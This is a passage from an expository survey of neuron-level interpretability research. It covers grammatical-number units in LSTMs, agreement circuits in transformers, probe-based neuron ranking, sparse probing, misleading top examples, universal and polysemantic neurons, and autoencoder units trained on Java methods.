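Lakretz and colleagues then trained a regression, a probe that predicts a number instead of a category, on the outputs of all the units. It accounted for 85% of the variation in depth in held-out sentences. A few units had weights more than three standard deviations from the average, and they called these *syntax units*. A large weight does not prove that a unit matters, because weights also depend on how the units correlate with each other. So they ablated the syntax units together and compared the result with ablations of 1,000 random sets of the same size. Accuracy fell by more than chance would explain in most of the tests with an intervening noun. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, the result was borderline (p = 0.052).

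One syntax unit, 1150, behaves in a way that is easy to interpret. Its cell value rises after the subject, stays high until the main verb, and then drops abruptly. This also happens when a relative clause with its own verb separates the subject from the main verb, and even when two nouns and two verbs come between them.

The syntax unit's weights to the number units are among the most extreme in the network. Lakretz and colleagues multiplied each incoming weight by the sending unit's highest output and measured how many standard deviations the result was from the average.

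| Connection from unit 1150 | Plural unit, 776 | Singular unit, 988 |
|---|---|---|
| To the forget gate | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| To the input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. Suppose its output is 0.8, its weights to the two gates are 5 and −5, and the other inputs to each gate sum to zero. The forget gate is then σ(4), or 0.98, and the input gate is σ(−4), or 0.02. After four words the cell still has about 93% of its value, compared with 6% if the forget gate were 0.5. When unit 1150 turns negative at the end of the dependency, the effect reverses and the number units can take in a new number.

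The weights make this account plausible, but the ablations show that it is incomplete. Lakretz and colleagues removed 1,300 units one at a time, including unit 1150, and accuracy on the hard sentences consistently fell to around chance only when they removed one of the two number units. Other units must therefore help to control the gates. The subject was also the first noun in every template in the ablation test, so a network that carried the first noun's number forward could pass.

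### Number in the other units

Neighbouring words still agreed after any single unit was ablated, so Lakretz and colleagues suspected that other units also encode number. They trained a linear probe on the cell values of all units except the two long-range ones, recorded at the subject. They then applied the probe at each later word in sentences whose two nouns differ in number.

They scored the probe by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random plural sentence above a random singular one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe is reliably wrong. The score stayed fairly high through "the boys near the" and then fell to about 0 at "car". It fell to 0 rather than 0.5 because the other units now encoded the number of "car" as clearly as they had encoded the number of "boys". Probes on the long-range units alone kept high scores throughout.

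Ten units in the second layer each predict the subject's number with an AUC above 0.9 while the network reads the subject, and each switches when the next noun has a different number. They also have separate weights for singular and plural verbs, as the long-range units do. Removing all ten of these *short-range units* harmed agreement in the easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random units.

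This network therefore has both a localised and a more distributed code for grammatical number. The distributed code handles the many sentences in which the verb agrees with the most recent noun, and the two long-range units handle the rest. The codes can also conflict. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units almost always encoded the right number even when the network produced the wrong verb form, perhaps because the short-range units outweighed them.

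In 2016, Linzen and colleagues saw a similar division in a small LSTM they had trained with number labels. One of its 50 units stored the number of the main subject, while another tracked that of the most recent noun. The later result is more surprising because nobody gave that network any labels.

### What a search by accuracy would have found

Le and colleagues found their face unit by its accuracy as a classifier. A similar threshold sweep for number could easily have picked a short-range unit. These units classify number well at the subject, and also just before the verb if both nouns have the same number. They fail only after the second noun in sentences where the two nouns differ in number. A researcher who didn't test such sentences could have reported a "number unit" that is useless for agreement in the sentences that make the task hard.

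Ablating single units has the opposite weakness. It missed the short-range units because they can replace each other, much like the copied units in the small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The researchers found the short-range units from their activations and weights, then confirmed their role by removing them as a group.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had already found signs of two codes for number in the same English network by probing whole layers. In *Under the Hood*, they trained a separate probe for each position between subject and verb and tested it at all the other positions. Probes trained at the subject did poorly on later words, while probes trained on the words in between worked well at each other's positions. Number therefore takes one form at the subject and a more stable form afterwards. The probes could not show that the stable form depends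 so heavily on two units, because each probe combined hundreds of units.

Giulianelli and colleagues also tested whether the network uses what the probes detect. They adjusted the network's activations slightly after it read the subject, so that the probe's prediction moved towards the correct number, before it read on. Accuracy on the test by Gulordava and colleagues rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and on its nonsense sentences from 70.7% to 75.6%. These gains are evidence about the network, but the method can't be used to improve it because the adjustment requires knowing the right answer.

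The two studies disagree somewhat about where mistakes come from. Giulianelli and colleagues found that number was already harder to decode at the subject in sentences the network would later get wrong. Lakretz and colleagues found that the long-range units usually held the right number even when the network made a mistake. Both findings could be correct, because the first study used natural sentences and the second used templates, and a probe on a whole layer may draw largely on the short-range units.

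### Twenty Italian networks

Lakretz and colleagues wrote that they had replicated their key findings in English networks with other random starting weights. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) ran a fuller test in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They took Gulordava and colleagues' published Italian network and trained 19 more on the same text, changing only the random start.

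In Italian, removing a single unit never reduced accuracy to chance. In the published network, removing the most important unit, 815, lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects with a singular attractor, and from 98% to 95% for singular subjects with a plural attractor. The researchers therefore ranked all 1,300 units by their individual effects and removed the top one, the top two, and so on up to the top ten.

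For plural subjects, average accuracy reached chance after about two removals, and every network reached it in fewer than four. Accuracy then fell to around 10%, which means the networks were choosing the singular verb in about nine sentences out of ten rather than guessing. Singular appears to be their default, and the long-range units mainly override it. Chance is therefore a slightly misleading threshold, because accuracy passes through 50% as the answers shift from mostly plural to mostly singular. The singular default also explains why removals reduced accuracy less for singular subjects.

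*Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) had reported a singular default in an LSTM language model, using a different method that traces how much each word contributes to a prediction. In the English network, however, singular subjects were harder than plural ones when the attractor was a common noun, and a separate unit encoded singular number. Lakretz and colleagues attributed this difficulty to word frequency, because the plural form "greet" is also the infinitive and the form used with "I" and "you".

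In 19 of the 20 networks, the top unit had the same gate and cell patterns as in English. The input gate opened at the subject and then closed, and the forget gate stayed open until the verb. In seven of them, one unit carried both singular and plural, with negative values for one and positive values for the other. Unit 815 works this way. Training therefore reliably produces the same mechanism but not the same arrangement of units.

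Gender works in much the same way. In "il bambino accanto alla madre è bello" ("the boy near the mother is beautiful"), the adjective has to be masculine like "bambino", despite the feminine noun in between. Removing the three most important units for this task lowered average accuracy to 56% for masculine subjects and 52% for feminine ones. Accuracy fell to similar levels for both, so the networks seem to have no default gender. In the published network, the most important unit for gender was unit 1100, which is different from the one for grammatical number.

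The researchers did not look for syntax units in Italian because they lacked the necessary resources. They also did not test why the code is so compact, but like Radford and colleagues, they suspect that the LSTM's gates are the reason.

### Two dependencies at once

If only one or two units store the number of a subject, they should be unable to store the number of a second subject before the first verb arrives. Lakretz and colleagues used this limit to predict which sentences the Italian network would get wrong.

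In "the son that the girls near the father love avoids", the outer subject "son" goes with "avoids" and the inner subject "girls" goes with "love". Both dependencies are long, and the network must track them at the same time. The long-range units should already hold the number of "son" when the network reads "girls", and the short-range units should switch to the number of "father". The network should therefore fail on the inner verb, even though the inner verb is closer to its subject than the outer verb is.

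The researchers compared such sentences with two easier kinds. In "the son says that the girls near the father love", the first dependency ends before the second begins, so the units can handle the dependencies one after the other. In "the son that the girls love avoids", the inner subject and verb are adjacent, so the short-range units can help.

The results matched the prediction. The network made almost no errors when the dependencies came one after the other, and it did much better than chance on the outer verb of nested sentences. When the two subjects differed in number, it made many errors on a short inner dependency but still did better than chance. On a long inner dependency it did worse than chance, because it usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject.

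Recordings of unit 815 fit this explanation. In nested sentences, the unit held the outer subject's number until the outer verb. In the successive sentences, it returned to about zero after the first verb and then stored the second subject's number. A unit that only carried the first noun's number forward could not do this, so the Italian result answers part of the objection to the English templates.

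Lakretz and colleagues then asked whether people have the same difficulty. They showed sentences to 61 psychology students, all native Italian speakers, at a rate of one word every half second. The students had to report any error, and the researchers counted how often they missed a verb with the wrong number.

| | Italian network | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| More errors on the inner verb than on the outer one | Yes | Yes |
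| Mismatched subjects cause more extra errors when the inner dependency is long | Yes | No significant difference |
| Long inner dependency, mismatched subjects | Worse than chance | Slightly better than chance |

The first row is the most striking because the outer dependency is always the longer one. The second row goes against the idea that people rely on an equally small mechanism. The readers' advantage in the third row was only just significant (p = 0.028).

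The comparison is also not quite even, which could account for part of the gap. The students did 40 practice trials at the start of each of two sessions and were told after every trial whether they had answered correctly, while the network had no practice on these sentences. The students also judged a verb they could see, whereas the network had to predict it.

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, trained recurrent networks on artificial sentences with several levels of nesting. All the networks handled longer dependencies than those in their training data, but none reliably handled deeper nesting. The LSTM-based networks did well on the outermost and innermost levels and poorly on the middle ones.

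Networks without LSTM cells can also fail on the inner verb, which weakens that failure as evidence for the two-unit mechanism. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested the English LSTM and four sizes of the transformer GPT-2. The largest GPT-2 was almost perfect when the inner dependency was short. When the dependency was three words longer, with a phrase such as "near the cabinet", all four sizes fell below chance if the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. The LSTM fell below chance in this case and also when the inner subject was plural and the other two nouns were singular. The ablations and recordings are therefore the main evidence for the LSTM's mechanism, and the nested errors are consistent with it.

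### Agreement in transformers

A transformer can attend to the subject when it predicts the verb, so it does not need a unit that holds the subject's number through the words in between, but it still has to represent the number somewhere. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, searched the residual streams of seven language models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they selected the 1% of units (768 in GPT-2 XL) whose activations differed most in size between correct and incorrect sentences.

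Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on new sentences by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from less than one point in a DeepSeek model to 21 points in Gemma. These losses are small compared with the 44 points the LSTM lost from zeroing one unit. But the average covers many phenomena besides agreement, and the researchers chose units by how they respond, not by the effect of removing them. A model may not depend on a unit that responds strongly, as with the short-range units in the LSTM.

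The selected units show that different kinds of agreement have something in common. Subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement ("these cars"), and agreement between a pronoun and the noun it refers to shared about 15% to 23% of their units with each other, but only 6% to 8% with other phenomena.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, instead searched the feed-forward neurons of Pythia models over the course of training and selected them by their estimated effect on the verb. The models learned agreement within the first 2% of training and their accuracy barely changed afterwards, but the number of neurons needed at the subject generally kept falling. In most of the ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model, most of the remaining neurons had also mattered earlier.

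In the final version of Pythia-1B, which has about 131,000 feed-forward neurons, the researchers assembled a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons act at the subject, the head carries the subject's grammatical number to the last word before the verb, and eight neurons there affect which verb form follows. In the intact model, the correct verb was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. When the researchers fixed the circuit's activations at their averages, it was only about twice as probable. Swapping the circuit's activations between a singular and a plural sentence moved the model's preference 83% of the way to the other verb.

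The ten neurons at the subject are active for plural nouns and respond to singular nouns about as weakly as to words that are not nouns. This resembles the Italian LSTMs, where the long-range units mainly carried plural and singular was the default. Unlike the LSTMs, however, the attention head carries grammatical number along a single direction in its output, which combines many values, rather than in one unit. Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand and do not regard the circuit as complete, since a second attention head and neurons at the preposition carry some of the same information.

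## Testing every neuron of a transformer language model against labelled features

Yao and colleagues searched a transformer for the neurons behind a single grammatical rule. Other researchers start with text labelled for many properties, such as parts of speech, language or the occupation of a person mentioned, and test every neuron in a model against those labels. The largest model in the main study of this kind has about half a million neurons, too many to inspect by hand, so the results depend heavily on the method used to select neurons.

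The results also depend on what counts as a neuron. The earlier studies call any number in a layer's output a neuron, which in a transformer means any number in the residual stream. Later studies mostly test the neurons in feed-forward layers, where a property is more likely to be represented by a single neuron.

### Ranking neurons by the weights of a probe

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, developed a five-step ranking method on LSTM networks that translate or predict the next word.

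1. Run labelled sentences through the frozen network and record every neuron's activation at each word.
2. Train a linear probe to predict each word's label, such as "noun" or "verb". The probe has one weight for every pair of neuron and label.
3. For each label, sort the neurons by the absolute size of their weights.
4. Starting from the largest weight, take neurons until they make up a small percentage of the label's total. The neurons taken for any of the labels go to the top of the ranking.
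5. Raise the percentage step by step and append the neurons that each step adds.

Here is an example with four neurons and two labels.

| Neuron | Weight for "noun" | Weight for "verb" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

The absolute weights add up to 10 for each label. At 50% of that total, the method selects A for nouns and C for verbs. At 80%, it selects A and B for nouns and C and A for verbs, so B is added at this step and D comes last.

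An L1 penalty alone would spoil the ranking by discarding neurons that duplicate stronger ones. Dalvi and colleagues therefore added an L2 penalty, which keeps groups of correlated neurons together. This combination of penalties is called the elastic net.

To check the ranking, they zeroed all but a tenth of the probe's inputs. In the English language model, the probe named the part of speech correctly for 92.9% of words with all neurons, 54.2% with only the top tenth and 18.4% with only the bottom tenth, so the ranking clearly separates more useful neurons from less useful ones. But when they trained a new probe on each group, accuracy was 85.8% for the top tenth and 62.4% for the bottom tenth. In an English translation network, the bottom tenth reached 80.6%, so even the lowest-ranked neurons hold much of the information.

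The baseline of always giving each word its most frequent part of speech is also high, at 91.6% accuracy, so a probe can do well largely by recognising words.

In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues applied the method to BERT and three other models. They trained new probes on increasing numbers of top-ranked neurons until accuracy was close to that of a probe using every neuron. In BERT, a probe using 400 of the 9,984 neurons identified parts of speech with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 96.0% using all of them. More detailed labels for each word's role in the sentence required 1,500 neurons. Selectivity, the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on one with random labels, rose from 14 to 32 points when the part-of-speech probe used only the 400 neurons, so the smaller probe relied less on memorising words.

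The number of neurons involved varied with the label. In the LSTMs, much of the probe's weight was on a couple of neurons for names of months, but was spread over several dozen for nouns and verbs. Durrani and colleagues likewise found that interjections needed fewer neurons than nouns.

### Good probes with bad rankings

These studies used the same kind of probe to rank the neurons and to score the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, argued that a good probe could therefore produce a high score even if the ranking was poor. They tested this on a multilingual version of BERT, in 156 combinations of language, layer and grammatical property, such as tense or gender.

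Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings of neurons. The first used the weights of a linear probe, as Dalvi and colleagues had done. The second came from a Gaussian probe, which assumes that activations follow normal distributions and adds the most helpful neuron at each step. The third sorted neurons, without a probe, by how much their average activation differs between labels. They tested each ranking with both probes, along with reversed and random rankings.

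In almost half of the combinations, both probes did best with the top-ranked neurons, worse with random ones and worst with the reversed ranking. In the rest, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own ranking, so a researcher comparing only the final scores would have preferred the wrong ranking. The Gaussian probe also had lower selectivity, so some of its high accuracy came from memorising words.

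Their other objection was that a neuron can encode a property without the model using it. Zeroing neurons was a poor test, since the researchers could usually zero about 400 of the 768 numbers in layer 2 without changing the model's output. They had more success moving the selected neurons towards another label:

new activation = old activation + α × (average for the new label − average for the old label)

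The factor α falls from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the last. A change counts as a success if the model predicts the same word with a different value of the property, such as "made" instead of "makes". The table gives the success rate in layer 12 at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons changed in brackets.

| Property | Linear probe's ranking | Gaussian probe's ranking | Difference in averages |
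|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian method often had the best probing scores, but the neurons it selected were the least effective here. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the neurons that encode a property overlap only partly with those the model uses.

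The experiment somewhat favours the ranking by averages, because it moves each neuron in proportion to the difference in averages, and that ranking selects the neurons with the largest differences. Multiplying the difference by as much as 8 may also push activations well outside their normal range. The result shows that these neurons can change the predicted word, but not that they normally determine it. The warning about probing scores still holds, because the experiment doesn't favour the Gaussian or linear ranking in this way, and the Gaussian ranking's neurons had less effect than the linear ranking's in most cases.

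### Probes that read only k neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited the probe to *k* neurons. With *k* = 1 this is close to the threshold classifier, and raising *k* shows how much other neurons add. They tested the feed-forward neurons of seven Pythia models, from 70 million weights and 12,288 neurons to 6.9 billion weights and 524,288 neurons. The labels covered more than 100 features, including grammar, the language and source of a text, two-word phrases, and facts about people.

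For each feature and layer, the procedure was as follows.

1. Record the activations on labelled tokens. For a property of a whole text, such as its language, average each neuron's activation over the text.
2. Keep the 1,024 neurons whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the feature.
3. Choose *k* of them. The simplest rule takes the largest differences. A slower one trains a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights and repeats.
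4. Train a new probe on the chosen neurons and score it on held-out examples.

Many of the features are rare, so the researchers scored the probes by F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If a fifth of the tokens have a feature, a probe that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of only 0.33.

These are the average scores over all models and features, using the best layer for each.

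| Neurons in the probe | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in averages | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Random neurons | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

One well-chosen neuron scored higher on average than eight random ones, and adding seven more well-chosen neurons raised the score by only 0.06. A search for the best possible set of eight reached 0.90, though it often ran out of time. Scoring on held-out examples removes most of the selection effect, but choosing the best layer by those same scores brings a little of it back. Gurnee and colleagues did not report scores for an untrained copy of the model, so the table does not show how much of the 0.83 came from training.

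### French, "social security" and false statements

Some of the clearest single neurons responded to a particular kind of text. The researchers tested nine European languages using proceedings of the European Parliament, and found neurons that were active on almost all tokens in one language and almost none in the others. Averaging over a text could make a neuron that responds only to French nouns look like one that responds to all French, so they also checked the French neuron token by token. It responded to French in general and to French names in other languages. Other neurons responded specifically to US patent documents or a particular programming language.

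Ablating the French neuron in the smallest model raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average and hardly affected other languages. In the largest model, ablating one such neuron raised the error by 0.2%. A neuron can therefore classify French very well even when the model barely depends on it.

Two-word phrases gave a different result. The researchers looked for neurons that respond to "social security" but not to "social" or "security" in other phrases, and repeated the test for 20 more phrases. Many neurons distinguished the target phrase almost perfectly. But on a broad sample of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. They had looked specialised because the test's negative examples all shared a word with the target phrase.

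Several such neurons can still identify a phrase together. Suppose three neurons each activate at 1 on "social security" and on many other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their sum is 3 on "social security" and at most 1 on anything else, so a threshold of 2 identifies the phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons whose sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in their sample. This is superposition, and it suits phrases well because only one two-word phrase can end at any token.

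A probe that scores better with more neurons does not prove superposition. A model could represent "living female footballer" with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football. The probe would then need all three neurons, even though each has one clear meaning.

Neurons for facts about people were less specific than their labels. Most of the neurons that seemed to respond to athletes in one sport responded to nearly any word connected with that sport, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. Ablating single neurons for sex, occupation or being alive had little effect on the model's answers about these facts. These neurons may only respond to facts that earlier layers have already computed, or other neurons may duplicate them.

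The researchers also hoped to find a neuron for false statements, but probes that used few neurons did poorly. Accuracy rose until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. Even that probe may have detected the model's surprise at an unexpected ending rather than falsehood.

### Early layers and larger models

The neurons that responded to many phrases were mostly in early layers, while those for languages and types of text were mostly in the middle. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that early layers combine tokens into words and phrases, which far outnumber neurons. In partial support of this, neurons in the first quarter of the layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative constants, which in a simple mathematical model help suppress interference between features that share neurons. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because other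 causes could produce the same pattern.

Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but the trend varied by feature. Facts and programming languages became easier to read from one neuron as models grew. Parts of speech and two-word phrases changed little, perhaps because even small models learn them early. Some simple features of the text became harder to read from one neuron. A small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, whereas a larger one has room for separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. No single neuron in the larger model then matches the label "all capitals", although the model represents capitals in more detail.

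### Top examples that mislead

A score gives little information about what else a neuron responds to, so researchers often read the texts that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how unreliable this can be. For neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, the top sentences from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

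The researchers repeated this with 25 randomly chosen neurons, 33 random directions and four text collections. Two people looked for a pattern in each list of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists of top examples for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random samples. The neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections.

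Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the illusion to the geometry of the activations. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours that share features unrelated to that direction, so the top ten will almost always look coherent.

Some meanings held across collections. For about 1.6% of the neuron-word pairs tested, the word became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, as the neuron's activation rose in all four collections, whereas almost no pairs would do so by chance.

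These neurons were numbers in a layer's output, which may be why random directions did just as well. Feed-forward neurons can also be misinterpreted. One in the smallest Pythia model responded to a wide variety of phrases, but 16 of its top 20 examples in a sample of 10 billion tokens were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Another neuron in the sparse-probing study identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, although titles made up less than half of the text that activated it. The rest was section headings, which were too rare among the random negative examples to lower the score.

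*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) constructed an input for each neuron instead of collecting examples. The inputs for single neurons generally did not resemble any word, while those for groups of 250 to 450 neurons came close to real words.

### Few neurons recur in other training runs

If a neuron's meaning depends on accidents of training, a model trained from a different random start should not have the same neuron. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random start. They recorded every feed-forward neuron's activation on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others.

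With so many candidates, some correlation will be high by luck. The researchers therefore looked for the best match among random mixtures of the neurons in each layer, and subtracted its correlation from that of the best-matching single neuron. A neuron whose best matches average 0.80, compared with 0.25 for mixtures, has an excess of 0.55. They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a cutoff they admit is arbitrary.

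Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 (1.3%) counted as universal, compared with 1.3% in a small Pythia model and 4.2% in the small GPT-2. Most universal neurons were inactive on most text and strongly active on a little of it, as one would expect of a neuron with a single meaning. Many responded to one word or part of a word, and for 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there was a neuron that responded mainly to tokens starting with that letter. Others responded to the previous token, the position in the text, plurals, negation, or topics such as places in Japan.

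The 96% to 99% of neurons that fail the test may still represent things that the other copies also represent. Two copies can hold the same information along different directions, and a neuron with five meanings will fail if its closest counterpart shares only one of them. The Italian LSTMs likewise divided singular and plural among their units in different ways.

Neurons that recur across networks do seem to matter. Dalvi and colleagues ranked the neurons of their translation networks by correlation with other networks. Removing the top 50 lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) later found that ablating universal neurons significantly worsened GPT-2's predictions, and that more than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later training checkpoints.

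### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers now treat a neuron with one clear meaning as the exception. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, early methods for explaining neurons assumed that some correspond to a single concept, but later studies found that individual neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

Some newer methods therefore look for all of a neuron's meanings. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to break down what activates a neuron, group the parts into separate meanings and revise the explanation of each by checking it against the neuron's activations. These explanations predicted activations significantly better than explanations written in a single pass. A longer explanation can cover more cases, so better prediction alone does not show that the neuron has exactly the meanings listed.

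Standard measures may also exaggerate how unrelated a neuron's meanings are. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested language models on words with several senses, such as "bank". Among neurons that the usual scores flag as having several meanings, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated them contained the same word in different senses. Such a neuron may simply respond to the word. The share is probably lower in ordinary text, since the dataset consisted of ambiguous words, but the result is still a good reason to compare inputs that share a meaning with inputs that share only a spelling.

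Large sets of neurons still have specific effects. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 of a model's 458,752 neurons as linked to parts of speech. Disabling them changed the part of speech of the next predicted word in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% when the same number of random neurons in each layer were disabled. However, a change in part of speech is not necessarily a grammatical error, and the random neurons may be less active. Disabling equally active neurons that have no link to grammar would be a better comparison.

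### Neurons for languages and cultures

Researchers have found many language-specific neurons since the French neuron, but they now usually select a set for each language. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) suppressed such sets to see which language a model would fall back on. Setting the neurons to zero did not produce this fallback, so the experimenters had to set them to −1 in Llama 3.1 8B and to −2.5 in Mistral Nemo. Zero removes a neuron's contribution, while a negative value reverses it, so the experiment shows that these neurons can push a model away from a language, but not that the model needs them to use it.

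Amplifying the neurons has not reliably made models more capable either. In one experiment, *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) selected language neurons using the questions from a multilingual reasoning test, then amplified them when testing the model on the same questions. Reusing the questions should have favoured the method, but scores showed no sign of improvement. The test contains little text, which may have made the selection unreliable.

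A language neuron may partly reflect what people tend to write about in that language. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) selected about 1% of the feed-forward neurons in four models as language neurons and about 1% as culture neurons, allowing the two sets to overlap. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were not among the language neurons. Both kinds were concentrated in the upper layers, whereas Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found neurons for types of text mostly in the middle layers. The researchers fixed the 1% in advance, so it is not an estimate of how many of a model's neurons are specialized for a culture, and a different cutoff could change the overlap.

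*Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a version of Llama 3.1 activated 67% of its specialised neurons, compared with 57% for the less multilingual Llama 3. It proposes this share as a measure of how well a model uses its knowledge in other languages, but two models are too few to establish that.

Directions may isolate a language more cleanly than neurons do. In *LangFIR* (2026), removing two directions per layer from Llama 3.1 8B made its predictions substantially worse in the target language and had a negligible effect on other languages. The exception was English, where removing the directions changed almost nothing in most layers, possibly because the model's handling of English is hard to separate from its general concepts.

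## Units in autoencoders trained on Java methods

It is less obvious what to look for in a network trained on programs than in one trained on text, which has categories that people already use, such as French or plural. Saletta and Ferretti took the threshold sweep that Le and colleagues had used for faces and applied it to Java methods, the named blocks of code that make up a Java program. They used more than 400,000 methods from popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The collection came from *A Convolutional Attention Network for Extreme Summarization of Source Code* (2016), a study on predicting a method's name from its body.

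### Three ways to turn a method into numbers

An autoencoder needs inputs of a fixed length, so Saletta and Ferretti converted each Java method into a list of numbers. They tried three ways of doing this and trained a separate autoencoder for each way.

*code2vec* (Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2018) converts a method into a syntax tree, in which an "if" statement, for example, branches into its condition and the code that depends on it. It lists paths through the tree that connect one name or value to another, gives each path a vector, and averages these vectors with learned weights. Alon and colleagues trained the network on 14 million methods to predict each method's name. For each method, it outputs a list of 384 numbers.

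The second, doc2vec, treats the code as ordinary text and gives similar documents similar lists of 300 numbers. The third, ast2vec, is Saletta and Ferretti's own method. It applies the doc2vec technique to the syntax tree, as Saletta explains in the doctoral thesis *Artificial Intelligence for Program Comprehension*. A "word" is a node together with the nodes directly below it, and a "sentence" is a walk through the tree from one leaf to another. Neither doc2vec nor ast2vec needs labels.

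The autoencoder takes 300 inputs, narrows through layers of 200 and 100 units to a code layer of 30, then widens through layers of 100 and 200 units before rebuilding the input. Saletta and Ferretti tested the code layer and the two layers after it, 330 units in all. They left out the encoder because they expected the later layers to hold more relevant features.

### Labels for programs

The first label is based on *cyclomatic complexity*, a standard measure of the number of independent paths through a piece of code. A method starts with one point and gets another for each conditional statement, switch case, loop and Boolean condition. Here is a short method that counts the long words in a list.

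```java
int countLong(String[] words, int limit) {
    int count = 0;
    for (String w : words) {
        if (w != null && w.length() > limit) {
            count++;
        }
    }
    return count;
}
```

It gets one point to start with, one for the loop, one for the "if" and one for the second condition after "&&", which makes 4. The formal definition uses a diagram with a box for each step and an arrow to every step that can follow it:

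*V* = *e* − *n* + *p*,

where *e* is the number of arrows, *n* the number of boxes and *p* the number of separate diagrams. The example has six boxes and nine arrows, counting one from the end of the method back to its start, so *V* = 9 − 6 + 1 = 4. Saletta and Ferretti labelled a method complex if it scored at least 10.

The second kind of label uses the method's name, on the assumption that programmers choose names that summarise what the code does. A method counts as positive if its name contains a given word, such as "sort" or "hash". This is a rough rule. For example, "allocate" contains "locate", although reserving memory has little to do with finding something.

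As a control, the researchers also split the methods at random.

### The best units

These are the best units' scores on balanced samples, where guessing scores 50%.

| Label | code2vec | doc2vec | ast2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Complexity of at least 10 | 62% | 82% | 89% |
| "sort" | 63% | 74% | 77% |
| "find" | 63% | 87% | 70% |
| "search" | 70% | 64% | 87% |
| "locate" | 60% | 59% | 63% |
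| "hash" | 91% | 71% | 60% |
| "crypt" | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| "hash" or "crypt" | 79% | 68% | 59% |

The ast2vec unit for complexity makes 78% fewer errors than guessing, while Le and colleagues' face unit makes 48% fewer than its own baseline. Saletta and Ferretti were not surprised that ast2vec did best on complexity, since its vectors come from the syntax tree. But complex methods also tend to be long. Half of the methods in the 2016 study's training sets have at most about 25 tokens, and a method needs nine decision points to count as complex, so most complex methods must be much longer than that. A unit that tracked only length could therefore score well. Running the same threshold sweep on the number of tokens would have shown how well length alone predicts complexity.

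The results for names are hard to reconcile with units that detect general ideas. "Find", "search" and "locate" mean nearly the same thing, yet doc2vec does far better on "find" than on "search", ast2vec does the reverse, and none of the three models does well on "locate". The units may respond to particular families of methods that share a word, or some may detect the word itself. Code2vec works from the body of a method, but neither of the researchers' papers mentions removing the name from the text or tree that doc2vec and ast2vec received.

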